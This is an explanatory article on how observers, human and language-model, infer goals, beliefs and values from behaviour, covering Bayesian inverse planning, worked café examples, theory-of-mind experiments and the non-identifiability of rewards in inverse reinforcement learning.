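# Inferring Intentions and Values from Actions: AI Models under Partial and Full Observation

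## What does it mean to infer an intention or a value from actions?

Inferring intentions and values from actions means working out from what an agent does what it is trying to achieve and what it cares about. People do this all day, mostly without noticing. For example, a driver who sees a pedestrian slow down at the kerb guesses that she wants to cross. Such guesses rely on what psychologists call *theory of mind*, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use them to explain or predict behaviour. The problem also matters to computer scientists, because a machine that helps people or works alongside other machines does better if it can infer their goals.

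All of this work involves an *observer*, the person or AI model that draws the conclusions, and an *observed agent*, the person, program or AI model whose actions the observer interprets.

### One walk, several explanations

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, describe a student, Harold, who walks from his dorm room to the campus library on a Sunday morning and reaches for the front door, which is locked. The obvious explanation is that he wants a book, thinks the library has it, and wrongly thinks the library opens on Sundays. But Harold may be almost certain that the library is closed and need the book so badly that a slim chance justifies the walk. Or, if he is carrying a book due tomorrow, he may know that the door is locked and be heading for the night drop box.

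The field has separate terms for the things on which these explanations differ. A *goal* is the outcome an agent aims at, here having one book or being rid of another. An *intention* is what the agent is trying to bring about with a given action or plan. Harold intends to get the book by walking to the library now, whereas a friend with the same goal might intend to get it by ordering a copy. A *belief* is what the agent takes to be true, with more or less confidence. A *preference* ranks one outcome above another, such as a finished essay above a free morning. *Values* are the lasting preferences and principles by which an agent ranks outcomes across situations. If Harold returns books on time in every season, even when it's inconvenient, that begins to look like a value. We can make a fair guess about his goal from one Sunday walk, but we can infer very little about his values.

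Published work does not always keep these apart. Psychologists often use "desire" for both goals and preferences, and Baker and his co-authors state in the 2011 paper that they did not try to distinguish an agent's general desires from its intentions at a particular moment. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) sketches a distinction between general preferences, which apply across situations, and goals, which arise afresh in each one. Those general preferences are the closest this literature comes to values, but they are a thin version, because a preference for one lunch over another involves no principle.

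Harold's case also shows why the inference is hard. A strong desire with a weak belief produces the same walk as a mild desire with a confident belief, so the two trade off against each other and the walk alone cannot settle the balance. Context does much of the work. The desperate-for-a-book story is more plausible at midnight on Saturday than at noon on Tuesday, when anyone would expect the door to open. (That many different values fit the same actions is a provable result, which a later section takes up.)

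### Inverse planning

To infer an intention or a value from actions, an observer has to assume something about how minds produce actions. The usual assumption is that agents seek rewards and avoid costs, given what they believe. Liu and Spelke (2016) describe this as a long-proposed principle of intuitive psychology that children apply by age five.

In their 2009 paper, Baker and colleagues turned the assumption into a calculation. A planning program takes a goal and a map of the surroundings and computes which actions would serve the goal. *Inverse planning* runs the other way: for each goal the agent might have, the observer asks how likely a roughly rational planner with that goal would be to act as the agent did. Goals that make the observed actions likely gain credence and the others lose it. The bookkeeping is Bayes' rule:

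P(h | a, s) = P(a | h, s) × P(h | s) ÷ Σ P(a | h′, s) × P(h′ | s)

Here *h* is a hypothesis about the agent, such as "she wants to reach the exit", *a* is the observed action or sequence of actions, and *s* is the situation, meaning the layout and the options open to the agent. P(h | s) is the *prior*, the probability the observer gives the hypothesis before seeing the action. P(a | h, s) is the *likelihood*, the probability of the action if the hypothesis is true. The sum Σ runs over every hypothesis h′ under consideration and makes the results add up to 1. P(h | a, s) is the *posterior*, the probability the observer gives the hypothesis after seeing the action. A hypothesis can also combine a belief with a desire, in which case the posterior gives a probability for each pair.

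The likelihood has to come from a theory of choice. If agents always took the best option, a single slip would reduce the right hypothesis to zero. Most work therefore uses the Boltzmann choice rule, also known as softmax, under which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its utility:

P(a | h, s) = exp(β × U(a, h, s)) ÷ Σ exp(β × U(a′, h, s))

U(a, h, s) is the utility of action *a* in situation *s* if *h* is true of the agent. It equals what the agent gains from the action minus what the agent loses by it. When the outcome is uncertain, U is the expected utility given the agent's beliefs. The sum runs over all the actions a′ available to the agent, and exp is the exponential function. The *rationality parameter* β sets how closely choices follow utility. At β = 0 the agent picks at random, and when β is large it almost always picks the best option. Only differences in utility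 affect the probabilities, because a constant added to every option's utility cancels out.

β also gives the observer a standing temptation. Baker and colleagues open the 2009 paper with a woman who walks down a street, stops, turns and runs back the way she came. An observer who allows her only one fixed goal has to put the turn down to a low β, that is, to erratic behaviour. One who allows for goals that change, or for errands on the way to a final goal, can explain it as a change of mind or a letter dropped in a mailbox. What looks like noise depends on which explanations the observer admitted at the start.

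### Two cafés

To apply both formulas, suppose a woman is choosing between two cafés. Reaching café A takes an effort of 1, and reaching café B takes an effort of 3. Her favourite is worth 5 to her and the other is worth 3. The observer knows all these numbers but not which café is her favourite, and initially considers both equally likely. The rationality parameter is 1.

| If the favourite is | Utility of going to A | Utility of going to B | Chance of choosing A | Chance of choosing B |
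|---|---|---|---|---|
| Café A | 5 − 1 = 4 | 3 − 3 = 0 | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| Café B | 3 − 1 = 2 | 5 − 3 = 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The chances in the upper row come from the choice rule. Since exp(4) is about 54.6 and exp(0) is 1, the chance of A is about 54.6/55.6. In the lower row, the longer walk exactly cancels the advantage of the favourite, so she is equally likely to choose either option.

If she goes to B, Bayes' rule gives 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.018 × 0.5), so the probability that B is her favourite rises from 0.5 to about 0.97. If she goes to A instead, the probability that A is her favourite is 0.982 × 0.5 ÷ (0.982 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5), or only about 0.66.

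The difference comes from how likely the woman would be to make the same trip if she preferred the other option. A woman who prefers A would almost never walk to B, so the trip to B is about 28 times as likely if B is her favourite. The trip to A is only about twice as likely if A is her favourite, because a woman who prefers B would also go to A half the time to avoid the longer walk. Choices that require effort or sacrifice therefore reveal more about an agent's preferences, since few motives other than a strong preference would explain them, while an easy choice could also be due to laziness.

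If both cafés were equally far away, either choice would raise the probability that the chosen café is her favourite to 0.88. The extra distance to B makes a trip there stronger evidence and a trip to A weaker evidence. The stronger evidence is also rarer, because an observer who starts at even odds should expect her to walk to B only about a quarter of the time. Greater rationality would not make a trip to A much more informative. As β grows without limit, a trip to B makes the observer certain that B is her favourite, while a trip to A never raises the probability that A is her favourite above two-thirds.

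The observer in this example sees everything except the answer. A hidden circumstance changes the sums, as the next section works out.

### Do people reason this way?

Baker and his co-authors tested the account in 2009 on 16 participants, who watched a small circle move through a maze containing three marked goals. The animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. In some versions, a wall in the maze had a gap that offered a short cut to goal B. When the circle went around the wall instead of through the gap, participants rated B as less likely. When the wall was solid, the same path gave no evidence against B, and they rated it as likely as goal A. As in the café example, an agent heading for B would have avoided the unnecessary detour.

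The best-fitting inverse-planning model, in which goals occasionally change, correlated with people's ratings at 0.97. A version with a single fixed goal reached 0.82, but a crude rule that assumes the agent wants whatever it last moved towards reached 0.96. On most paths, the rule and the full calculation give the same answer. They differed when the latest steps suited goals A and B equally and only the earlier detour distinguished them. In those cases, participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B, as the planning models did, while the crude rule rated them about equally likely. A high overall score on goal recognition is therefore weak evidence of inference unless the test includes cases where such a rule fails.

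The food-truck experiments of 2011 added beliefs, which the maze experiments didn't need because the circle could see everything. In one example, a graduate student leaves his office to find lunch. Three trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, visit the campus, but it has only two parking spots, and a building hides the far one from him. He sees the Korean truck in the near spot, walks past it and around the building, finds the Lebanese truck there, and walks back to the Korean one. The observer has to infer which truck he likes best.

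Participants answered that he wanted the Mexican truck, which was not there. He walked past the Korean truck, which suggests that he wanted one of the other two and thought it might be behind the building. He then turned back from the Lebanese truck, which rules that one out. Participants also concluded that he had set off wrongly expecting to find the Mexican truck in the far spot. A rule that an agent wants whatever it moves towards cannot produce this answer, because he never moves towards a Mexican truck.

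*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) gives the fullest account of the calculation behind the model. For every combination of starting belief and desire, the model calculates what the student could see from where he stood, how a rational agent would revise its beliefs on seeing it, and how likely an agent with those revised beliefs and desires would be to take the next step. The last calculation uses the Boltzmann rule, with a small penalty for each step. Multiplying the results together with the prior gives the joint posterior over beliefs and desires.

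Across the 54 scenarios in the 2011 study in which the student finished his walk, the model's predictions correlated at 0.90 with what the 16 participants thought he wanted and at 0.76 with what they thought he had believed. For a version of the model in which the student already knows where every truck is, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.11. The 2017 paper compares further variants over 73 scenarios. Its first experiment has the same number of participants and the same 78 starting scenarios as the 2011 study, so it appears to be a fuller analysis of the same data, not a replication. The paper also tests the assumption that walking takes effort. Without that assumption, the model's fit to desire ratings fell from 0.91 to 0.75 and its fit to belief ratings from 0.78 to 0.10. People's judgments about the student evidently depend on how far he was willing to walk. In the 2011 results too, going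 straight to a nearby truck showed only that he probably liked it better than the others, while longer detours supported stronger conclusions.

One result in the 2017 paper gives the theory less support. A formula that used only motion cues, with ten weights fitted to the ratings, matched the belief judgements about as well as the full model did (0.77 against 0.78), though it did worse on desires and its predictions fell into two clusters.

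The second experiment of 2017, with 176 participants recruited online, reversed the task. Participants knew what the agent liked (Afghan food over Burmese, and Burmese over Colombian) and had to work out where three food carts stood, which only the agent could see. The Afghan and Burmese carts could be open or closed. In one scenario, the agent looks at the north spot, moves on until he can see the west spot, then returns north and eats there. Participants overwhelmingly placed the Burmese cart in the north, a closed Afghan cart in the west, and the Colombian cart in the east, where he never looked. Across all the scenarios in this experiment, the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with participants' judgements, compared with 0.61 for the motion formula. Observers can evidently use another agent's behaviour to learn about a world they cannot see.

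These experiments measure how closely human judgements match those of an *ideal observer*, a calculation that draws the best possible conclusion from exactly the evidence available. They don't show that people read minds correctly, because the student was a shape on a screen, with no real lunch preference to check answers against. The studies also assume that the person being watched is approximately rational. Baker and his co-authors acknowledged in 2017 that people may make this assumption even in settings where real humans plan badly, and there an observer would mistake blunders for preferences.

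### What the observer cannot see

Outside the laboratory an observer rarely has everything that the café example supplied. Several different things may be missing:

- Some of the actions. The maze animations of 2009 stopped before the circle arrived, and people were least sure early in the path.
- The surroundings, such as the positions of the food carts.
- The options and payoffs. An observer who does not know that café B is a long walk will read too little into a trip there.
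- What the observed agent knows. The food-truck displays shaded the area outside the student's view, so participants could tell what he had and had not seen. Without the shading, his turn at the corner is much harder to interpret.
- The agent's reasoning. Harold's private weighing of his chances would settle the matter at once, but the door and the walk are all that anyone sees.

Under *partial observation*, the observer lacks information about some of the actions, circumstances, payoffs or knowledge states that bear on the inference. Under *full observation*, the observer has all the evidence that the experimenter counts as relevant, though not necessarily the answer. Both terms describe the observer's view, and the agent's own view may be partial in either case. The student could not see behind the building, but participants saw the whole campus, so they had full observation of an agent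 with a partial view. With the food carts, the agent could see things that the participants could not. An observer who confuses the two views assumes that the agent knows what the observer knows, and then finds its behaviour senseless.

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, took an early neural-network approach to the task. Instead of writing a planning model by hand, they trained a network, ToMnet, to predict the behaviour of many simulated agents in small grid worlds, so that it would need only a few observations of a new agent. One part of the network compresses the agent's past episodes into a short vector that represents its character, another does the same for the current episode so far, and a third uses both to predict the agent's next move or the object it will finally take. What the network learns across all agents serves as a prior, and the vector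 for a particular agent serves as a posterior. For simple agents that chose actions at random with fixed probabilities, the predictions came close to those of exact Bayesian inference.

ToMnet's predictions also reflected how much effort a choice took. Some agents in the training population received a large penalty for every step and so mostly took the nearest object. After seeing an agent make a long detour to a distant object, the network predicted that it would seek the same object again from anywhere on the grid. After seeing an agent take the nearest object, the network made the more cautious prediction that the agent would again take something close by. Rabinowitz and his co-authors had built the agents and knew their rewards, so they could check the predictions against what the agents did next, which was not possible in the food-truck studies.

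Many of these agents could see only a small area around themselves. In one test, objects sometimes swapped places when an agent reached an intermediate target. If the swap happened out of its sight, the agent headed back to where its favourite object had been. ToMnet's input included the swap, but it still predicted that the agent would act on its outdated belief. These predictions were mostly correct, although they changed too gradually at the edge of the agent's field of view. Psychologists use the same design with children in the Sally-Anne test.

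The observer itself always saw the true state of the grid. In one experiment, Rabinowitz and colleagues limited its record of past actions to a single step from each of up to ten episodes, and its predictions improved as the number of episodes grew. They did not hide parts of the world from the observer, leaving that to later work.

| Experiment | What the observer sees | What the observed agent sees |
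|---|---|---|
| Mazes, Baker and colleagues, 2009 | The whole maze and the path so far | The whole maze |
| Food trucks, Baker and colleagues, 2011 | The whole campus, the path and the student's field of view | Whatever is in his line of sight |
| Food carts, Baker and colleagues, 2017 | The path and the walls, but not the carts | Whatever is in its line of sight |
| ToMnet, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2018 | The whole grid, with all or some of the past moves | Everything, a small window or nothing, depending on the agent |

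Language models entered the field when researchers gave them written theory-of-mind tasks. Early models scored well below people, and newer ones improved quickly. But Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) recount in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* that small changes to the same tasks could sharply reduce accuracy.

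## How can missing information be told apart from poor inference?

When a language model misjudges what someone wants, it may have reasoned badly or lacked evidence that any observer would need. The wrong answer looks the same in both cases. The *information limit* is the uncertainty that remains even for an ideal observer with the same evidence, so better reasoning cannot reduce it. The *inferential limit* is how much worse an actual observer does than an ideal one with the same evidence, and more evidence does not by itself fix the reasoning behind it.

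### A café that may be closed

Suppose café A is closed on 40 per cent of days, at random. The woman from the earlier example checks whether it is open before she sets out. The observer knows the 40 per cent figure but cannot see whether A is open today. She always eats somewhere, so when A is closed she walks to B, whichever café she prefers. The rest of the example is unchanged.

A trip to B now has two possible explanations, and the observer has to allow for both:

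P(goes to B | favourite is B) = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.70

P(goes to B | favourite is A) = 0.6 × 0.018 + 0.4 × 1 ≈ 0.41

Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives 0.70 ÷ (0.70 + 0.41), so the probability that B is her favourite is about 0.63. The same walk raised it to 0.97 when the observer knew that A was open, because a woman who prefers A would then make that walk only 2 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent now.

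An ideal observer therefore stays unsure. An observer who answers 0.9 has reasoned badly, even if B does turn out to be her favourite.

### Splitting the error in two

*Log loss* measures this. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the observer gave to the true answer. The loss is 0 if that probability was 1, 0.69 if it was 0.5, and 2.30 if it was 0.1. The unit is the *nat*, and a fair coin toss has an uncertainty of 0.69 nats.

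Write p(h) for the ideal observer's posterior and q(h) for the actual observer's. If each hypothesis is true as often as the ideal posterior implies, the actual observer's expected log loss splits exactly into two parts:

−Σ p(h) ln q(h) = −Σ p(h) ln p(h) + Σ p(h) ln [p(h) ÷ q(h)]

The first term on the right, the information limit, is the *entropy* of the ideal posterior. It measures how unsure an ideal observer still is and does not depend on the actual observer's answer. The second term, the inferential limit, is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* from the ideal posterior to the observer's. It measures the extra loss from believing q when the evidence supports p. It is zero when the two posteriors agree and positive otherwise, and it grows without bound as the observer nears certainty that something possible is false.

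The table applies the formula to four observers who have seen the woman walk to B. All losses are in nats.

| Probability given to B | How an observer might reach it | Information limit | Inferential limit | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.63 | Weighs both explanations correctly | 0.66 | 0 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | Ignores the walk | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | Allows too little for a closure | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.92 |
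| 0.97 | Assumes that A was open | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.32 |

An observer who answers 0.9 does worse than one who ignores the walk. Accuracy would not show this, because the observers who answer 0.63, 0.9 and 0.97 all name B as the favourite and are all right 63 per cent of the time. They differ in *calibration*, the match between how confident an observer is and how often the observer is right.

A model's average confidence can roughly match its accuracy even when its confidence in each guess barely indicates whether that guess is right. In *Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a language model read negotiations and guessed what one party cared about most. It was right slightly more than half the time, and its stated confidence averaged 0.537 when it was right and 0.520 when it was wrong.

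A single case can't reveal overconfidence either. If B is her favourite, the observer who said 0.9 loses 0.11 nats, while the ideal observer loses 0.46. If B isn't her favourite, the overconfident observer loses 2.30 nats and the ideal observer loses 0.99. Researchers who score answers against the truth therefore need many cases to average out luck, but those who can calculate the ideal posterior, here 0.63, can compare even one answer with it.

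### What full observation changes

Now the observer can also see whether café A was open. Before the observer checks, her walk to B has already raised the probability that A was closed from 0.4 to 0.72, because she always goes to B when A is closed.

| What the observer learns | Chance of learning it, given the walk to B | Probability that B is the favourite | Remaining uncertainty (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
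| Nothing more | – | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| A was open | 0.28 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| A was closed | 0.72 | 0.5 | 0.69 |

If A was closed, the choice reveals nothing, and the observer's uncertainty rises from 0.66 to 0.69 nats. The expected uncertainty still falls, to 0.28 × 0.15 + 0.72 × 0.69 ≈ 0.54 nats. A single disclosure can make an ideal observer less certain, but more information never does so on average. The average reduction can be small, though. Here the observer knows every relevant fact except the answer, and most of the uncertainty remains.

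Gelpí and colleagues gave a language model a similar problem with forced choices. Alice, a fictional office worker, chose a meal on four occasions, but on three of them illness, her location or a lack of options kept her from the foods she liked. When the researchers asked the model directly what she preferred, it assigned a probability of 0.62 to plain or comfort food and 0.05 to two of her real preferences. It had treated meals she could hardly avoid as evidence of her taste.

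Actual observers may respond to full information quite differently from an ideal one. For example, an observer might answer 0.9 after a walk to B, whatever the facts about café A. With full information, the observer's expected loss stays at 0.92 nats, but the information limit is now 0.54 and the inferential limit rises from 0.26 to 0.38. The inferential limit rises because part of the error that was due to missing information under partial observation is now due to poor inference.

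The observer who assumed that A was open shows the opposite pattern. If this observer answers correctly once the facts are known, the expected loss drops from 1.32 to 0.54 nats, a gain of nearly 0.8, while an ideal observer gains only 0.12 from the same facts. Most of the original loss came from a reasoning error, the failure to allow for something out of sight. An experimenter who compared only the scores before and after would wrongly attribute that loss to missing information.

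### Scoring against an ideal observer

Researchers use four main designs to separate the two limits. The table shows what each would involve in the café example.

| Design | In the café example | What it can isolate | What it cannot isolate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal-observer score | Compare the answer with 0.63 | The size of each limit | The step at which the reasoning went wrong |
| Full-information control | Reveal whether A was open and ask again | Errors that survive complete evidence | Whether the errors that vanish came from missing facts or from poor handling of uncertainty |
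| Fixed record with one factor changed | Show the same walk to observers who differ only in their own favourite café | The influence of that factor | Errors that are the same in every version |
| Stated mental states | Say what the woman believed about A and ask again | Errors in working out what she believed | Why the observer could not work it out |

Only the ideal-observer score measures both missing information and poor inference. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, applied it to a game that doesn't require reasoning about other minds. One of four buttons shows red 90 per cent of the time, and the other three show red half the time. The player presses buttons for between 2 and 15 rounds and then names the biased one. Even the best possible strategy identifies it in only 67.8 per cent of games, because the colours sometimes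 point to the wrong button.

The researchers then took the results that each player had collected and calculated how often perfect reasoning about them would have found the button. The gap between that rate and the player's success rate is the inference loss. The gap between 67.8 per cent and that rate is the sampling loss, which comes from pressing less useful buttons. The 46 people who finished the study lost 1.5 percentage points to sampling and 5.8 to inference. Eight language models that reasoned at length before answering lost an average of 5.1 points to sampling and 2.9 to inference. The best models and people had about the same overall success rate, roughly 61 per cent, so this difference could not have been seen from the overall rate alone. Sampling loss does not arise for an observer who only watches, but an observer who can ask questions or choose where to look may be responsible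 for some of the missing information.

An inference loss of a given size can have several causes. Guiomar and colleagues simulated players who each had one fault. Players who barely used the accumulated evidence in the final choice lost 39 more points to inference and nothing to sampling. Players who clung to early results or forgot them lost between 17 and 21 more points to inference and a few more to sampling. To find the cause, researchers have to look at the pattern of choices as well as the total.

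Researchers can also do part of the calculation themselves. In the main experiments by Gelpí and colleagues, an agent moves between rooms to reach one of three restaurants, any of which may be closed. In one case, it walks towards the Japanese restaurant, turns back and eats at the Chinese one. This route is good evidence that the agent likes Japanese food best if the Japanese restaurant was closed, but suggests weak or inconsistent preferences if it was open. The researchers compared seven language models with an exact Bayesian calculation on ten such routes, and GPT-4o did best of the seven.

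None of the seven models gave answers that correlated significantly with the exact ones when asked directly for probabilities. The researchers then asked each model only how likely each move would be under each possible preference, and a program applied Bayes' rule. The results correlated with the exact answers for all seven models. When the models had to apply Bayes' rule to their estimates themselves, the results correlated only for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and the larger Llama 3 model. The other four could apparently estimate how likely individual moves were but not combine those estimates. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the experiment's design is of more lasting interest than the scores.

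Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, measured the Kullback-Leibler term itself. Their models recommended flights to a simulated traveller and had to infer the traveller's preferences from five rounds of choices. They estimated each model's beliefs with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to extract information from the model's internal activations. They calculated the divergence between those beliefs and an ideal Bayesian assistant's. After the last round, it was 0.35 for a version of Gemma 2 trained to imitate the ideal assistant and 0.45 for a version trained on the traveller's actual choices. Some of this divergence may come from errors in the probe.

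The same researchers compared recommendations with the traveller's real choice and with the ideal assistant's recommendation. Even the ideal assistant sometimes misses the real choice because it lacks information, so only the second comparison isolates poor inference. The imitating version agreed with the assistant in 84 per cent of cases and the other version in 69 per cent. A plain count of errors does not show how serious each one is. Both versions disagreed with the assistant more often when it was nearly undecided, and a disagreement there matters little. When the imitating version was wrong, it gave an average probability of 52 per cent to the assistant's second choice and 17 per cent to its last. For the other version, the figures were 48 and 26 per cent.

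None of this requires observers to carry out Bayesian calculations. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), which models how people learn what others value, specifies the problem an observer must solve and leaves open how the brain solves it. A quick rule of thumb that produced 0.63 would have no inferential limit in this case, though it might have one in another.

### Supplying the missing information

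A full-information control needs no ideal observer, which makes it easier to run, but its results are harder to read. Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026), in *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, placed two language-model agents in a simulated house, one as a robot and one as a person, and had each predict the other's next action. Normally each agent knew only about objects that it had seen. In the control, which the researchers ran on two Llama 3.1 models, both agents knew where every object was at all times. The best score for naming the right type of action rose from 35 to 46 per cent. (A later section looks at what added information does more generally.)

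A complete map of the house does not show which of several sensible jobs the other agent will do first, so the remaining errors are not necessarily failures of reasoning. Without an ideal-observer score, nobody knows how far above 46 per cent a perfect predictor would have come.

The control also changed the behaviour that the agents had to predict. The partner now knew where everything was too and no longer had to search, and in the basic set-up the household tasks took 43 per cent fewer simulation steps. The scores before and after are therefore for different tasks. A cleaner control would keep the partner's actions the same and give the extra facts only to the observer.

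Extra information can also come close to giving away the answer. In some runs, the agents received a description of what the partner was visibly doing, such as walking in the hallway. A lenient score accepted either the partner's current action or its next one, while a strict score accepted only the next. With the complete map available, the description raised the larger Llama model's lenient score by 8.6 points in the robot's role and 6.6 in the human's, but did not improve its strict score in either role. The description had helped the model recognise an action already under way, not anticipate the next one. Szlatincsán and colleagues also point out that such descriptions make the prompt longer, so the effect of the information can't be separated from the effect of the length.

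A more targeted version of the same idea is to state the intermediate mental states outright. In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test*, Ackerman (2026) devised a text game in which characters put objects into containers and move them while others come and go. The player can tell a teammate what a container holds, ask someone else, or pass. Telling loses the player half a point, so it helps only if the teammate is wrong about the contents. In the control, Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each character knew or believed and kept the rules the same.

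For models that answered without writing out any reasoning, accuracy at distinguishing a teammate's true beliefs from false ones rose from 64.3 to 97.4 per cent when the prompt stated the beliefs. These models could evidently act on a belief once they were given it, so most of their errors must have come from failing to work out the belief from the story or to hold it in a usable form. In a harder condition, where the best move was sometimes to lie to an opponent, accuracy rose only from 14.8 to 28.6 per cent, so most of the difficulty there has other causes. The control provides little evidence about goals and values, because the listed states are mainly about who knows what.

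A list is also easier to read than a story. Ackerman tested this kind of effect separately by adding irrelevant events to some stories and, in others, adding changes of knowledge or belief while holding the number of events constant. For models that answered at once, irrelevant events made little consistent difference, while extra changes of belief lowered accuracy on some tasks. This suggests that story length was not their main problem. Models that reasoned in writing were less robust, and their reasoning sometimes became confused when a story had extra events.

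### Holding the evidence fixed

The remaining design adds no information about the observed agent. Li and colleagues kept the transcripts of finished negotiations fixed and changed one other thing at a time, such as the payoffs of the model reading them. These changes shifted the model's conclusions about the other party. A later section gives the results.

In the café example, two observers would watch the same walk to B, one who prefers café A and one who prefers B. If they give different answers, the difference cannot come from what they saw. But if both answer 0.97, the design detects nothing, although both are badly overconfident. The design is good at finding a particular bias, but it doesn't measure how far the observers' inferences fall short overall.

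It also depends on the changed factor being irrelevant. An observer who knows nothing about local tastes might reasonably treat a personal preference for A as weak evidence that other people like A too. The two observers would then start from different priors, and their answers should differ. To rule this out, the experimenter has to tell the observers how the woman's preference came about, for example by a coin toss.

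### What an ideal observer has to assume

The ideal-observer score needs even more specification, because the figure of 0.63 depends on the closure rate, the prior, the effort of each walk, the value of each café and the rationality parameter. An observer who thought café A closed on only 4 per cent of days would be right to answer 0.9. That answer counts as poor inference in the example only because the observer knew the rate was 40 per cent. The observer and the scorer can easily assume different probabilities, as the restaurant experiments show. Gelpí and colleagues told the language models that restaurants were almost always open, but used a probability of 0.95 in their exact calculation. A model that took "almost always" to mean 0.99 would have departed slightly from the exact answers without making a mistake.

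The choice rule matters just as much. Suppose the observer can see that A is open, but thinks there is an even chance that the woman picks cafés at random (β = 0) or chooses as before (β = 1). A trip to B then gives a probability of only 0.66 that she prefers B, compared with 0.97 if the observer were certain that β = 1. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates an agent's preferences together with the habits and flaws that turn them into choices. A strange choice may reflect an unusual preference or a flawed decision, so the method averages over the possible flaws to get a posterior for the preferences alone, much as the café observer averages over open and closed days.

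Averaging still requires someone to list the possible flaws and give each a prior probability. In a grid world or a card game, researchers can supply every number because they wrote the rules. When a real person chooses lunch, nobody knows the closure rate, the appeal of each café or how carefully people choose, so there is no agreed posterior, such as 0.63, to compare an answer with. Researchers can then use the other three designs, or calculate the ideal posterior under several sets of assumptions and report how much it varies.

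## How much do actions reveal, even to the best observer?

An ideal observer can be unsure because it has seen too little behaviour, in which case more observations help. But some uncertainty would remain after any number of observations, because different values, combined with different ways of making decisions, can lead to exactly the same actions. When two hypotheses give every action the same probability, updating by Bayes' rule doesn't change the odds between them, so only the observer's prior distinguishes them.

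### Many values fit the same actions

Researchers in *inverse reinforcement learning* try to infer an agent's *reward function*, the rule that scores each action in each situation, from what the agent does. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) pointed out that this problem has no unique answer. A reward that is the same whatever the agent does makes every behaviour optimal, so it fits anything the agent might do. Many less trivial rewards also fit the observed behaviour. Ng and Russell chose among them by adding preferences, such as favouring rewards under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by a wide margin. These preferences select one reward, but nothing in the behaviour shows that it is the agent's actual one.

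The Boltzmann rule does better, because an agent that followed it with a constant reward would choose at random. Suppose the observer watches the woman from the café example for years. Café B is always two units of effort further away than café A, both are always open, and she goes to A on 98.2 per cent of days. The choice rule can be rearranged to give

ln [P(A) ÷ P(B)] = β × [U(A) − U(B)]

The left side is 4. Further observation cannot separate that 4 into β and a difference in utility, because women with quite different values for the two would produce the same number.

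| How she decides | What she must want, with effort included |
|---|---|
| Leans towards the better option (β = 1) | A, by 4 |
| Chooses more carefully (β = 2) | A, by 2 |
| Leans towards the worse option (β = −1) | B, by 4 |
| Goes to A on 98.2 per cent of days out of habit | Anything |

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves a general version of this. It splits an agent into a reward function and a *planner*, the procedure that turns rewards into actions. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function.

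Preferring the simplest explanation could lead the observer away from the truth, because some of the simplest ones are absurd. The agent might choose perfectly and want only to do exactly what it does. It might want the exact opposite and always pick its worst option, or want nothing and follow a fixed rule. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that such explanations are about as simple as any that fit. They argued that a realistic account, in which a person wants ordinary things and makes ordinary mistakes, is probably more complicated. Choosing the wrong explanation could also do harm, since a helper that believed the β = −1 row would keep steering the woman away from the café she likes.

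### What narrows the choice

Watching the agent in different situations removes some of the ambiguity. Suppose café B moves, so that both cafés are equally far away, and the woman now goes to A on 88 per cent of days. The logarithm falls from 4 to 2. Let *w* be how much more A is worth to her than B, and *c* how much she minds one unit of effort. The two situations give

β × (w + 2c) = 4

β × w = 2

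so βc = 1 and w = 2c. The difference between the cafés matters to her as much as two units of effort, which the observer could not have learned from either situation alone. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that an experimenter who can choose the situations needs relatively few of them to recover a reward function as fully as theory allows, provided that the agent chooses optimally.

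That proviso matters because the two equations have a second solution, β = −1, c = −1 and w = −2, in which the woman enjoys the extra effort, prefers café B and reliably acts against her own interests. Moving the cafés again would not rule this solution out, since at any distance she would make the same choices under either solution. The assumption that people dislike extra effort does rule it out, but that assumption has to come from outside the record of her choices.

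Knowing about particular biases helps similarly. Suppose the observer knows that β and c are both 1, and that the woman perceives every extra distance as twice what it is. In the original situation the imagined extra effort is then 4, which accounts for all of her 98.2 per cent, so she likes the two cafés equally. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies suggesting that explicit models of people's mistakes can improve estimates of what they want. But a woman who exaggerates distances and a woman who hates walking would make the same trips. To tell them apart, the observer needs other evidence, such as each woman's guesses about how far away the cafés are.

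Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every utility and halving β changes no choice in any situation, so nobody needs to know which version is correct. Ambiguity is a problem when explanations fit everything the agent has done so far but predict different actions next.

### Agents that are still learning

So far the woman has known her own tastes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study an agent that is still discovering its tastes, such as a film viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. The observer sees which films she picks but not how much she enjoys them.

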